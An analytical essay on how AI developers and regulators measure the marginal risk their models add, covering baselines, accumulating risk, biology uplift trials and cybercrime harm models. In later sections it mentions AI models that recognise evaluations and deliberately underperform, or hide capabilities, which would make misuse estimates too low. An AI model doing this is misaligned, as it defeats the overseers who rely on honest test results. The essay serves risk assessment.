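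### The technology of a past year

If the chosen year is early enough, using its technology as the baseline gives the same results as a baseline with no AI. But if that year's chatbots had already raised misuse risk to 1.05%, A's misuse figure falls from 0.3 to 0.25 points. Its misalignment figure stays at 0.1 if those chatbots were too weak to cause a catastrophe by themselves, so the sum is 0.35.

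*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compares fixed standards with marginal assessment. Under a fixed standard, a developer sets its risk threshold at a certain date, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. The Forum says this is clear and consistent, but objects that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

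This objection applies only if the developer's baseline holds the whole world fixed, not just its technology. Suppose a new terrorist group raises the misuse risk without AI from 1.0% to 1.2%, and the risk with A's model from 1.3% to 1.5%. A's misuse figure rises to 0.5 percentage points if it is measured against the old level of risk, although 0.2 of those come from the terrorist group. It is still 0.3 if measured against today's world with the old technology. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen define their "pre-AI" baseline by technology, which avoids the problem.

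A baseline with frozen technology also becomes harder to estimate over time. As attackers, defenders and ordinary search engines come to rely on AI, fewer people have recent experience of the world the analyst has to imagine. An estimate of what an attacker could do with 2023 tools will probably be less reliable in 2030 than it was in 2024.

The Forum also warns that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international standards. This is a serious objection to a voluntary limit, but a much weaker one when a regulator imposes the same limit on all the developers it oversees. Firms outside the regulator's reach could still gain an advantage by using weaker safeguards.

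### Each model against the last

Suppose that A's previous model, considered without B's, raised misuse risk to 1.2% and had a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. If the new model replaces it, the change adds 0.1 percentage points of misuse risk and 0.02 points of misalignment risk, for a total of only 0.12 points. If the new model were better aligned than the old one, the misalignment figure would be negative.

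A is consistent because it uses its old model as the baseline for both figures, rather than for misuse alone. But 0.12 points is the effect of one upgrade, and it leaves out the risk that the company's earlier models had already added. Five such upgrades add 0.6 points in total, even though no single upgrade comes close to the limit.

The answer also depends on whether the old model stays in use. If A had released the old model's weights, people could keep running it after the new model came out. The old misalignment risk would remain, and the new model would add its full 0.1 points instead of 0.02. The sum would rise to 0.2 points, even though neither model had changed.

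Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, object to this baseline particularly for open-weight releases. They accept that comparing a new language model with those already available can help estimate marginal risk. But they argue that it should not be the only comparison, partly because a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. They say it would be a "slippery slope" to let each open release depend on a comparison with the developer's last one.

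They add that a baseline of existing models could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Whether it does depends on the form of the limit. If each release may raise the total risk by a tenth of its current level, ten releases can take it from 1.0% to about 2.6%, with each step larger than the last. If each may add 0.1 percentage points, ten releases can take it to 2.0%. Risk then grows by the same amount with each release, but it still grows faster over time if developers release more models each year, as Raman and colleagues expect.

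### How small increases accumulate

Comparing each model with competitors' models can produce the same drift, even if no company uses its own previous model as the baseline. Alaga and Chen's "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They warn that each new model may then look safe because it adds little risk, even as the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable.

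Suppose instead that twelve firms release models in turn. Each model raises misuse risk by 0.1 percentage points above the level reached by earlier models, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Every firm's sum is 0.2 points against the post-AI baseline, so all twelve pass. After the twelfth release, misuse risk has risen from 1.0% to 2.2%. If all the models stay in service, misalignment adds almost 1.2 points.

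Against the pre-AI baseline, the first model's sum is also 0.2 points. If the second model's greater ability accounts for the extra misuse risk, its sum is 0.3 points and it fails. The second firm would then have to make its model safer to pass, and every later firm would face the same requirement.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else. If one company released a model without safeguards and misuse risk jumped to 2%, firm A could remove its own filters and still report little or no increase. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk. They also want developers to be prepared to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

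One approach the Forum suggests is for developers to commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now prevailing in the industry, and to share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. This could stop a race to remove filters. It wouldn't necessarily stop the drift, because a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests lets through more serious help as the model improves.

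### Misalignment in a world with other AI

A firm that measures misuse against the present world should be able to measure misalignment the same way. B's system might cause a catastrophe even if A did not exist, so the baseline misalignment risk is above zero. In the two-firm example the baseline is 0.1%, which lowers A's figure only from 0.1 to 0.0999 percentage points.

A much higher baseline makes little difference if the systems fail independently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk. The period appears to be five years, which would make 5% roughly 1% a year. The survey covers much more than misalignment, and according to the paper, bias may have inflated the answers. Even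 with a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe from other firms' systems, A's misalignment figure would still be 0.09 points.

Correlated failures matter far more. Suppose A and B use the same training method, which has a 0.1% chance of producing a system that causes a catastrophe. If the method is flawed, either system alone would cause a catastrophe. Krueger's *marginal risk is bs* compares this kind of case to drawing two aces when one is enough to win. The misalignment risk is 0.1% with one firm or with both, so each firm's present-world figure is zero and, as with misuse, a real danger counts against neither firm. The no-AI baseline gives each firm 0.1 percentage points, and the Shapley value gives each 0.05.

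A's misalignment figure of zero correctly describes what A can change by withdrawing, but it gives A a poor incentive. Suppose A develops a safer training method with a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, independent of the flaw in the old method. If only A adopts it, the world faces B's 0.1% risk plus A's 0.05%, and A's misalignment figure rises from zero to about 0.05 points. If both adopt it, the joint risk falls to 0.05%. With the present world as the baseline, A looks worse for adopting the safer method until B adopts it too.

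In practice, a developer might use the present world as the baseline for misuse and zero for misalignment. A reasonable defence of this mixture is that a rival's model can replace A's in an attacker's plans, but misaligned systems that fail independently don't replace each other. Starting misalignment from zero is a harmless shortcut when the risks are small and independent. In the two-firm example, the mixed sum is 0.1 + 0.1, the same as the consistent present-world sum to three decimal places.

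When failures are correlated, the shortcut overstates the risk A adds to the present world. A regulator might welcome that caution, but would still have to check separately for dangers that arise only when several firms' systems interact. Using different baselines for the two figures is harder to defend as a principle. If A is less responsible for an attack because someone else would have enabled it, A needs to explain why it isn't also less responsible for a takeover that someone else's system would have carried out.

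Mixing baselines can also distort A's choices. Suppose A can either add a filter that removes 0.04 points of misuse risk from the present world or make a repair that halves its own misalignment probability, but not both. Because of the shared flaw, the repair doesn't reduce the world's risk while B's system remains unrepaired. But the mixed sum still falls by 0.05 points, so the repair looks better than the filter.

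Measuring both figures against a world without AI avoids mixing baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* comes close to this by starting from a world without language models.

### What one firm's decision changes

The best argument for the present-world baseline is that only it shows what a firm's decision changes. In the original example, if A withdraws its model, the total risk falls by 0.2 points rather than 0.4, because most of the attackers who would have used A's model use B's instead. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who applies the same reasoning to charity. He measures the good people achieve by comparing what happens because of their actions with "what would have happened anyway".

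A firm deciding how to spend a safety budget has good reason to think this way. If A installs a filter that stops all misuse of its model while B's model remains unfiltered, the world's risk falls by 0.1 points. A firm that relied on the no-AI figure of 0.3 might choose the filter over another measure that would reduce risk twice as much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly holds that releasing an open model adds minimal risk if the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It also cautions that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause later.

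The argument depends on knowing what would have happened anyway, including how rivals would respond. The figure of 0.2 assumes that B does nothing. If B instead withdrew its model as soon as A did, A's decision would remove 0.6 points of risk. If B rushed out a more dangerous model to win A's customers, A's withdrawal could increase the risk.

It also assumes that A is deciding alone. Suppose each firm would install a filter only if doing so removed at least 0.15 percentage points of risk. A finds that its own filter would remove only 0.1 points and doesn't install it, and B does the same. If both installed filters, misuse risk would fall from 1.4% to 1.0%, a reduction of 0.4 points, which is more than the 0.3 needed to justify both. Krueger calls reasoning from marginal risk anti-cooperative for a similar reason. He thinks developers should coordinate to avoid building any AI that poses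 an unacceptable risk, and that a policy that takes everyone else's behaviour as given makes the lack of coordination seem normal.

Unlike either firm, a regulator makes a rule that applies to both. If it requires filters, A and B both act differently, so it should not treat B's model as fixed when assessing A's, or A's when assessing B's. Because a baseline should show what a decision changes, the regulator has reason to use a world without any of the models it controls, instead of the present world. If it controls all of them, that is the no-AI baseline.

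Most regulators control only some AI models. A national authority can't remove a foreign company's service from the rest of the world, and no authority can delete open weights from every computer that holds a copy. A regulator could include the models it can't control in the baseline when it estimates what its rule will achieve. But if it also includes them when it decides whether a new model meets the budget, every irreversible release makes the next one easier to approve. It can avoid this by measuring each new model against the no-AI baseline and reporting the risk from models beyond its control separately.

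## What controlled trials of uplift measure

Randomised trials provide the most direct evidence of what people can do without AI, which a developer needs to measure how much a model adds to misuse. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign each one to work with or without a model. Both groups, called arms, attempt the same harmless task, which needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Random assignment should make the arms roughly equal in talent and experience, so if one does much better, the model is probably the reason.

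In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. They recommend trials with at least three arms: people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift is the difference between the first and third arms. Comparing the second and third shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

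The main measure in these trials is a ratio: the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people without it. Like any relative increase, it means little without the baseline rate. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny, but a risk budget can't include it. The difference between the two success rates avoids both problems. "Uplift" can refer to either measure, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term partly because it doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity to estimate.

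### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous. Staff gave them safety training but did not teach them the methods, and assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

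The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the model arm completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Difference, model arm minus internet arm | 95% interval |
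|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring liquids (preliminary) | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells (central) | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA (central) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (central) | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA (follow-up) | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

All figures are in percentage points, and every interval includes zero. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, and people using them succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of model users succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is weak evidence.

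A statistical model fitted after the trial pooled all five tasks to give a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

### Why "no significant difference" is not zero

The main result, "no significant difference", means only that chance could explain the gap between the arms, and with nine successes among 153 people, chance could produce a large gap. The result therefore isn't grounds for a developer to enter zero uplift in its budget. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about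 12%.

A developer that must show its risk is below a limit needs to know the largest plausible uplift given the data, which is the upper end of the interval. Here that is 6.9 points, which would more than double the internet arm's success rate.

Suppose, crudely, that the yearly risk of a biological attack rises in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory, starting from Larkfield's baseline of 0.50%. The ratio of the two arms' success rates is 0.79, which taken literally would mean that the model lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If Larkfield reads the result as no effect, it enters zero in the budget. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the upper end gives an increase of 0.50 × 1.62, or 0.81 percentage points, which is about eight times Larkfield's whole budget of 0.1% a year. That increase is far from the best guess, but this trial alone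 can't rule it out.

The trial did rule out some larger effects. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 15-point rise that is well outside the interval. A trial co-author, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant effect run an equivalence test. The researchers state in advance the largest effect they would tolerate, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant uplift, but it would have failed this test with a tolerance of 3 points.

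Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. That is much too coarse for a budget like Larkfield's, because on the crude assumption above, a fivefold increase would add 2 points of risk, 20 times the limit. Finer measurements need far more people. If both arms succeeded 6.6% of the time, narrowing the interval to one point on either side of zero would take about 4,700 participants in each arm.

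### Newer models and other tasks

Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025, and later ones may help novices more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out where participants had failed. In the DNA task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI had chosen both suitable materials and a suitable method by their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many participants failed at a step that required only computation and on which the models often gave bad advice, so lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

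Even the older models helped substantially with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement, which is apparently an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. A developer that based its misuse estimate on this trial would get a much higher figure than one that used the laboratory results.

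*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a larger and more recent trial, with 527 red teams (groups that act as attackers), covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological threats, and biological threats were the least concerning. A result below a threshold is more useful to a regulator than "not significant" alone, but it doesn't mean that uplift is zero.

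New models come out faster than trials can test them. According to the METR article, four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. The article proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests in between. It proposes this only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, because a trial may show months after a release that the safeguards were too weak. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on automated tests. A formula for this would need many comparable trials, but the nine earlier evaluations in their review used different tasks and scoring methods.

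### Success at a task is not a catastrophe

The 5.2% in the model arm is the share of volunteers who finished some laboratory work in eight weeks, while Larkfield's budget concerns the probability that the world suffers a catastrophe in a year. Larkfield therefore couldn't add the trial's result to its misalignment probability, even if the trial were perfectly precise.

The trial does not measure how many people would attempt an attack, because every volunteer tried the tasks after being recruited and paid to do so. The researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory and most of the materials, and the participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The participants were all novices, so the result may not apply to trained biologists. The models had no safety filters, so the trial measured uplift before mitigation, and the public versions might have helped less.

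An analyst needs estimates of all these things to turn a success rate into expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* shows how much increases in the two can differ. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. My crude assumption for Larkfield would have made it five times as likely.

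### What the comparison arm can use

A trial measures uplift relative to the tools its comparison arm can use. Hong and colleagues wanted an arm without AI, so they blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. In a survey, 65 of the 76 people in that arm said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had, and seven did not answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion.

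If more people in the comparison arm use AI, the trial no longer measures against a no-AI baseline. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the success rate without AI, *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate with existing AI, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with the new model. If a share *c* of the comparison arm uses existing AI, the expected difference between the arms is

$$(p_1 - p_0) - c\,(p_e - p_0).$$

This is the uplift over no AI when *c* is 0, and the uplift over the AI that people already have, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>, when *c* is 1. Suppose the rates are 6% with no AI, 14% with existing AI and 18% with the AI being tested. The uplift is then 12 percentage points over no AI and 4 over existing AI. If half of the comparison arm uses existing AI, the measured uplift will tend to be 8 points, which is wrong for both baselines, and an analyst who doesn't know *c* can't correct it.

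This error is probably small in Hong and colleagues' trial. Even if the four participants who admitted using AI and the seven who didn't answer had all gained as much from it as the model arm did, the measured difference would be about 86% of the true difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues' definition of uplift leaves unclear how to treat AI in the comparison arm. They compare the model with search engines and commodity software "already available", but many of these products now have AI built in. If researchers follow the definition literally, their comparison will drift closer to a present-world baseline each year, even if they don't intend it to. Blocking AI preserves the older baseline, but participants then have to work with tools that fewer and fewer people use.

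Blocking AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't fully recreate a world without it, because participants also couldn't email experts or post questions on forums, as a real novice could. If a model partly replaces that kind of help, the trial could overstate the uplift.

Some researchers deliberately compare two AI models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the developer's Beam model helped novices plan biological work more than Kimi K3, another company's model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection used it as one input to its estimate of Beam's marginal risk, so the baseline is a version of the present world, where other AI models already exist. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot on a harmless programming task. People using the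 newer of two Anthropic models took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using the older one reached in eight. This shows how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

A trial with separate arms for no AI, existing AI and the new model would measure uplift against both baselines. The METR article says adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, although each extra arm needs enough people to give a useful interval.

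### Why misalignment has no equivalent trial

In an uplift trial, the control group attempts the task without the model. An equivalent control for misalignment would be the same model without any harmful intentions of its own. Nobody knows how to create this control, because researchers would have to remove the model's unwanted aims, leave its abilities unchanged, and confirm that they had succeeded. A developer that could do this would release that version of the model instead of the original.

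A control arm without the model gives the correct baseline for misalignment risk, but that baseline is always zero, so researchers would learn nothing from running the arm. They can compare how badly models trained in different ways behave in tests, but that comparison leaves out any danger the models share.

Uplift trials also don't measure intention, because the researchers tell the volunteers what to attempt. Much of what Larkfield's alignment staff need to estimate is whether the system would attempt something harmful. The model-only arm that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend doesn't help with this, since it measures what a model can do when asked.

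Misalignment can distort the misuse figure. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that recognises an uplift trial may perform below its real ability. If Larkfield's model did this, the people using it would succeed less often and the biosecurity staff would underestimate *d*. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the underestimate. The upper end of the interval is therefore a safe limit only if the alignment staff can show that the model wasn't underperforming.

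## Models that turn uplift into expected harm

Before Larkfield can enter the result of an uplift trial in its budget, it must estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Malcolm Murray and seven colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, gives a procedure for making these estimates. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, though they think it would also suit biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

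### Six steps from a scenario to a total

First, an analyst chooses scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use lists that allow 560 combinations, and they keep a small number that are plausible and likely to change if attackers have AI. Most of those they keep were common in the past.

In the second step, the analyst breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. An attempt usually has to pass through several stages, such as breaking into a network and then taking control of it, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each stage.

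In the third step, the analyst sets the baseline by estimating all four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The estimates come from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews them. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test involved only one expert and could not reveal errors that the expert shared with the historical record.

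In the fourth step, the analyst picks indicators of what an AI model can do. These are usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to uplift trials, which cost more and go out of date when a new model arrives.

In the fifth step, experts translate the scores into uplift. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a particular piece of malware if it had a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess and a plausible range for each of about five levels of difficulty, then discuss their answers and revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried having a language model play five different experts. Its estimates followed the same trends as those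 of one of two human groups, but it estimated less uplift from models that had mastered a benchmark made up entirely of hacking puzzles.

The sixth step is a simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the year's harm, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution of totals shows, for instance, the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion in a year.

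Suppose that without AI, 200 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is then $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 240, the attempts per group to six and the success rate to 2.5%, the expected harm rises by $160 million to $360 million. None of the three inputs rises by more than 25%, but together they raise the expected harm by 80%. An estimate based on a trial that measured only the success rate would put the increase at 25%.

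The procedure probably underestimates catastrophic risk. An attack that is more likely to succeed should attract more attackers, but the model estimates these two factors separately and omits the link. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about averages, so the simulation can miss rare, enormous attacks, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. They say the result would ideally be a total that a developer could compare with its risk limit, but credible estimates needed so much detail that they had to cover fewer scenarios.

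### A calibration for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues use the same structure to calculate what AI adds to the cost of cybercrime. For each route of attack *j*, harm is the number of attempts *N* times the probability of success *P* times the harm per success *h*. The increase is the sum with AI minus the sum without it:

$$\Delta H = \sum_j N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - \sum_j N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}.$$

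The second sum is the baseline, which they put at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They label the $500 billion a no-AI baseline, but it is an estimate of actual cybercrime from early 2026, when some criminals were already using AI, so it may include some of the harm that the model is supposed to isolate.

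They divide the $500 billion among ten routes, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Attempts rise by 10%, and 60% of the extra attempts succeed, which adds $12 billion (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). Over all ten routes, the increase is $67.9 billion a year, about 73% of it from phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms.

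The calculation counts harm only from the extra attempts. If existing ransomware groups also reached a 60% success rate, all 55,000 attempts together would cause $132 billion of harm, and the increase on this route would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. The figures for individual routes provide little independent evidence, because the team chose them to add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from tests in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%, and the team leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% for both kinds of attack on large companies would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The team also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled all the extra harm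 from phishing, fraud and the other common crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

### How an uncertain baseline enters the increase

Suppose a new model raises the cost of cybercrime by 1%. With a baseline of $500 billion a year, that adds $5 billion a year, but across the baseline's 90% interval the increase ranges from $1 billion to $10 billion. Under a limit of $3 billion, the model would pass at the low end and fail at the central estimate. Measuring the 1% more precisely would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is in the baseline.

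The increase here is a percentage of the baseline, so any error in the baseline produces the same percentage error in the increase. An error in the baseline would hardly change an increase estimated directly in percentage points.

Uncertainty about the percentage widens the range further. If the rise is between 0.5% and 2%, the increase could be anywhere from $0.5 billion to $20 billion, a fortyfold range. But both errors are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent and each roughly follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the 90% interval for the increase spans a factor of about 15.

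Estimating total harm with and without AI separately can make the estimated increase much less certain. Suppose one team puts harm without AI at $500 billion, give or take $50 billion, and another puts harm with AI at $505 billion, with the same margin. If their errors are independent, the difference is $5 billion, give or take about $71 billion. Using the same baseline in both totals avoids this problem, because an error in the baseline then changes the estimated increase only in proportion. In a simulation, the analyst would draw one baseline value per run and use it for both totals.

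Anterola and colleagues recalculated their results for three baselines and several ways of releasing the model:

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through a public service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
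| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

All figures are increases in billions of dollars a year. Anterola and colleagues compare them with a reference level of $1 billion, which they borrow from Californian law. Public access exceeds it with every baseline, so even a tenfold uncertainty need not prevent a decision. (The low figures for vetted customers depend on guesses about how many attackers the vetting would keep out.)

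The baseline does affect how good a developer's safeguards must be. To bring the increase down to $1 billion, the safeguards have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. That limit rises to 7.4% if the baseline is $100 billion and falls to 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

The baseline will also become harder to observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, including Murray and others from SaferAI) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It suggests that trials with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate uplift, because outsiders often can't see where attackers use AI.

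### A cyber threshold that avoids dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for cyber risk that does not depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing the whole 32-step attack on the simulated company network at least some of the time, within a fixed computing budget. Crossing it should trigger stronger safeguards but does not by itself decide whether the developer may release the model. They set the boundary at a success rate of zero because that is harder to dispute than a rate such as 5%. None of the earlier models they list had completed the attack. Both models released in April 2026 did, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten in its latest evaluation.

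They apply the rule by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But they specify the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single lucky run would still satisfy the rule.

The threshold doesn't follow from the harm model either. On the same assumptions about common crime, a model that never completes the attack adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, and one at the level of GPT-5.5 adds $55.9 billion. Both are far above the $1 billion reference, but only the second crosses the threshold. A regulator could use the threshold to decide which models need closer attention, but would still need an estimate of harm for a risk budget.

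### Why biology has no number

The same multiplication applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Analysts can check cybercrime estimates against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each quantity but cannot test their estimates against outcomes.

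Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Some mainly require information, while others require materials or practical skill. Suppose three stages each have a 50% chance of success and the three harder ones each have 5%. The whole attempt then succeeds about 0.0016% of the time. If AI made success at the easier stages certain, that chance would rise eightfold, to 0.0125%. If it instead raised the harder stages to 50%, the chance would rise a thousandfold, to about 1.6%.

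Existing tests concentrate on the stages that require information, so they provide little evidence of how close a model is to the larger rise. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole sequence, is still difficult for current models and has support across the field. The product can also be too low if the analyst considers only one way to complete each stage, because an attacker with several alternatives has a better chance than any one of them offers.

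For now, they describe only what a threshold would look like. It would apply when AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as two, with the uplift concentrated in the harder stages. The expert estimates for those stages do not exist yet. Even with them, Larkfield could not convert a doubling into percentage points without knowing the baseline chance of success, because a doubling is a relative increase. A figure like Larkfield's 0.50% would rest entirely on expert judgement.

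### Whether *T* limits an increase or a total

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep misuse risk below a threshold *T*. The developer chooses *T*, an amount of expected harm such as deaths or dollars of damage a year, to match a level of risk in its own safety policy.

*T* limits an increase in risk, because the developer estimates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk without it, and compares the difference with *T*. The wording of the main claim leaves unclear whether *T* limits this increase or the total risk. In one version, the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level". In another, it "does not increase risks" above *T*, which could mean either that it adds no more than *T* or that it does not push the total past *T*.

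Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant changes only *p*, so the increase is

$$U = aD \int_0^\infty \left[\,p_{\text{with}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\,\right] f(t)\,dt.$$

Safeguards reduce *U* by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers from the assistant and, without safeguards, would ask for five a day, finishing in 20 days. The developer hires people to attack its safeguards, and they spend 30 days getting around the safeguards for the same 100 requests. The attacker would then need 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers would give up sooner. If getting around the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, an attacker does better without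 the assistant, and *U* is zero.

An error in *a* or *D* changes the estimated increase proportionally, as does an error in the cybercrime baseline. Assuming a fixed number of attempts can matter just as much. In the example with 200 criminal groups, holding the groups and their attempts constant would cut the estimated increase from $160 million to $50 million.

The comparison point is less clear. In their summary, Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to imagine the world without its own assistant but with rivals' models still in it. Their formal model labels the same scenario "No AI assistant deployed", which could also mean no assistant from any company. The first reading gives a present-world baseline, and the second gives something close to a no-AI baseline. For firm A in the earlier two-firm example, moving from the first reading to the second would raise the misuse figure from 0.1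 to 0.3 percentage points.

The argument also depends on the model's alignment, because the developer has to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Murray and colleagues point out that underperformance in tests would lower the misuse estimates in every scenario. Larkfield's two figures could be wrong together, because a model deceptive enough to be dangerous by itself might also hide how much it could help an attacker.

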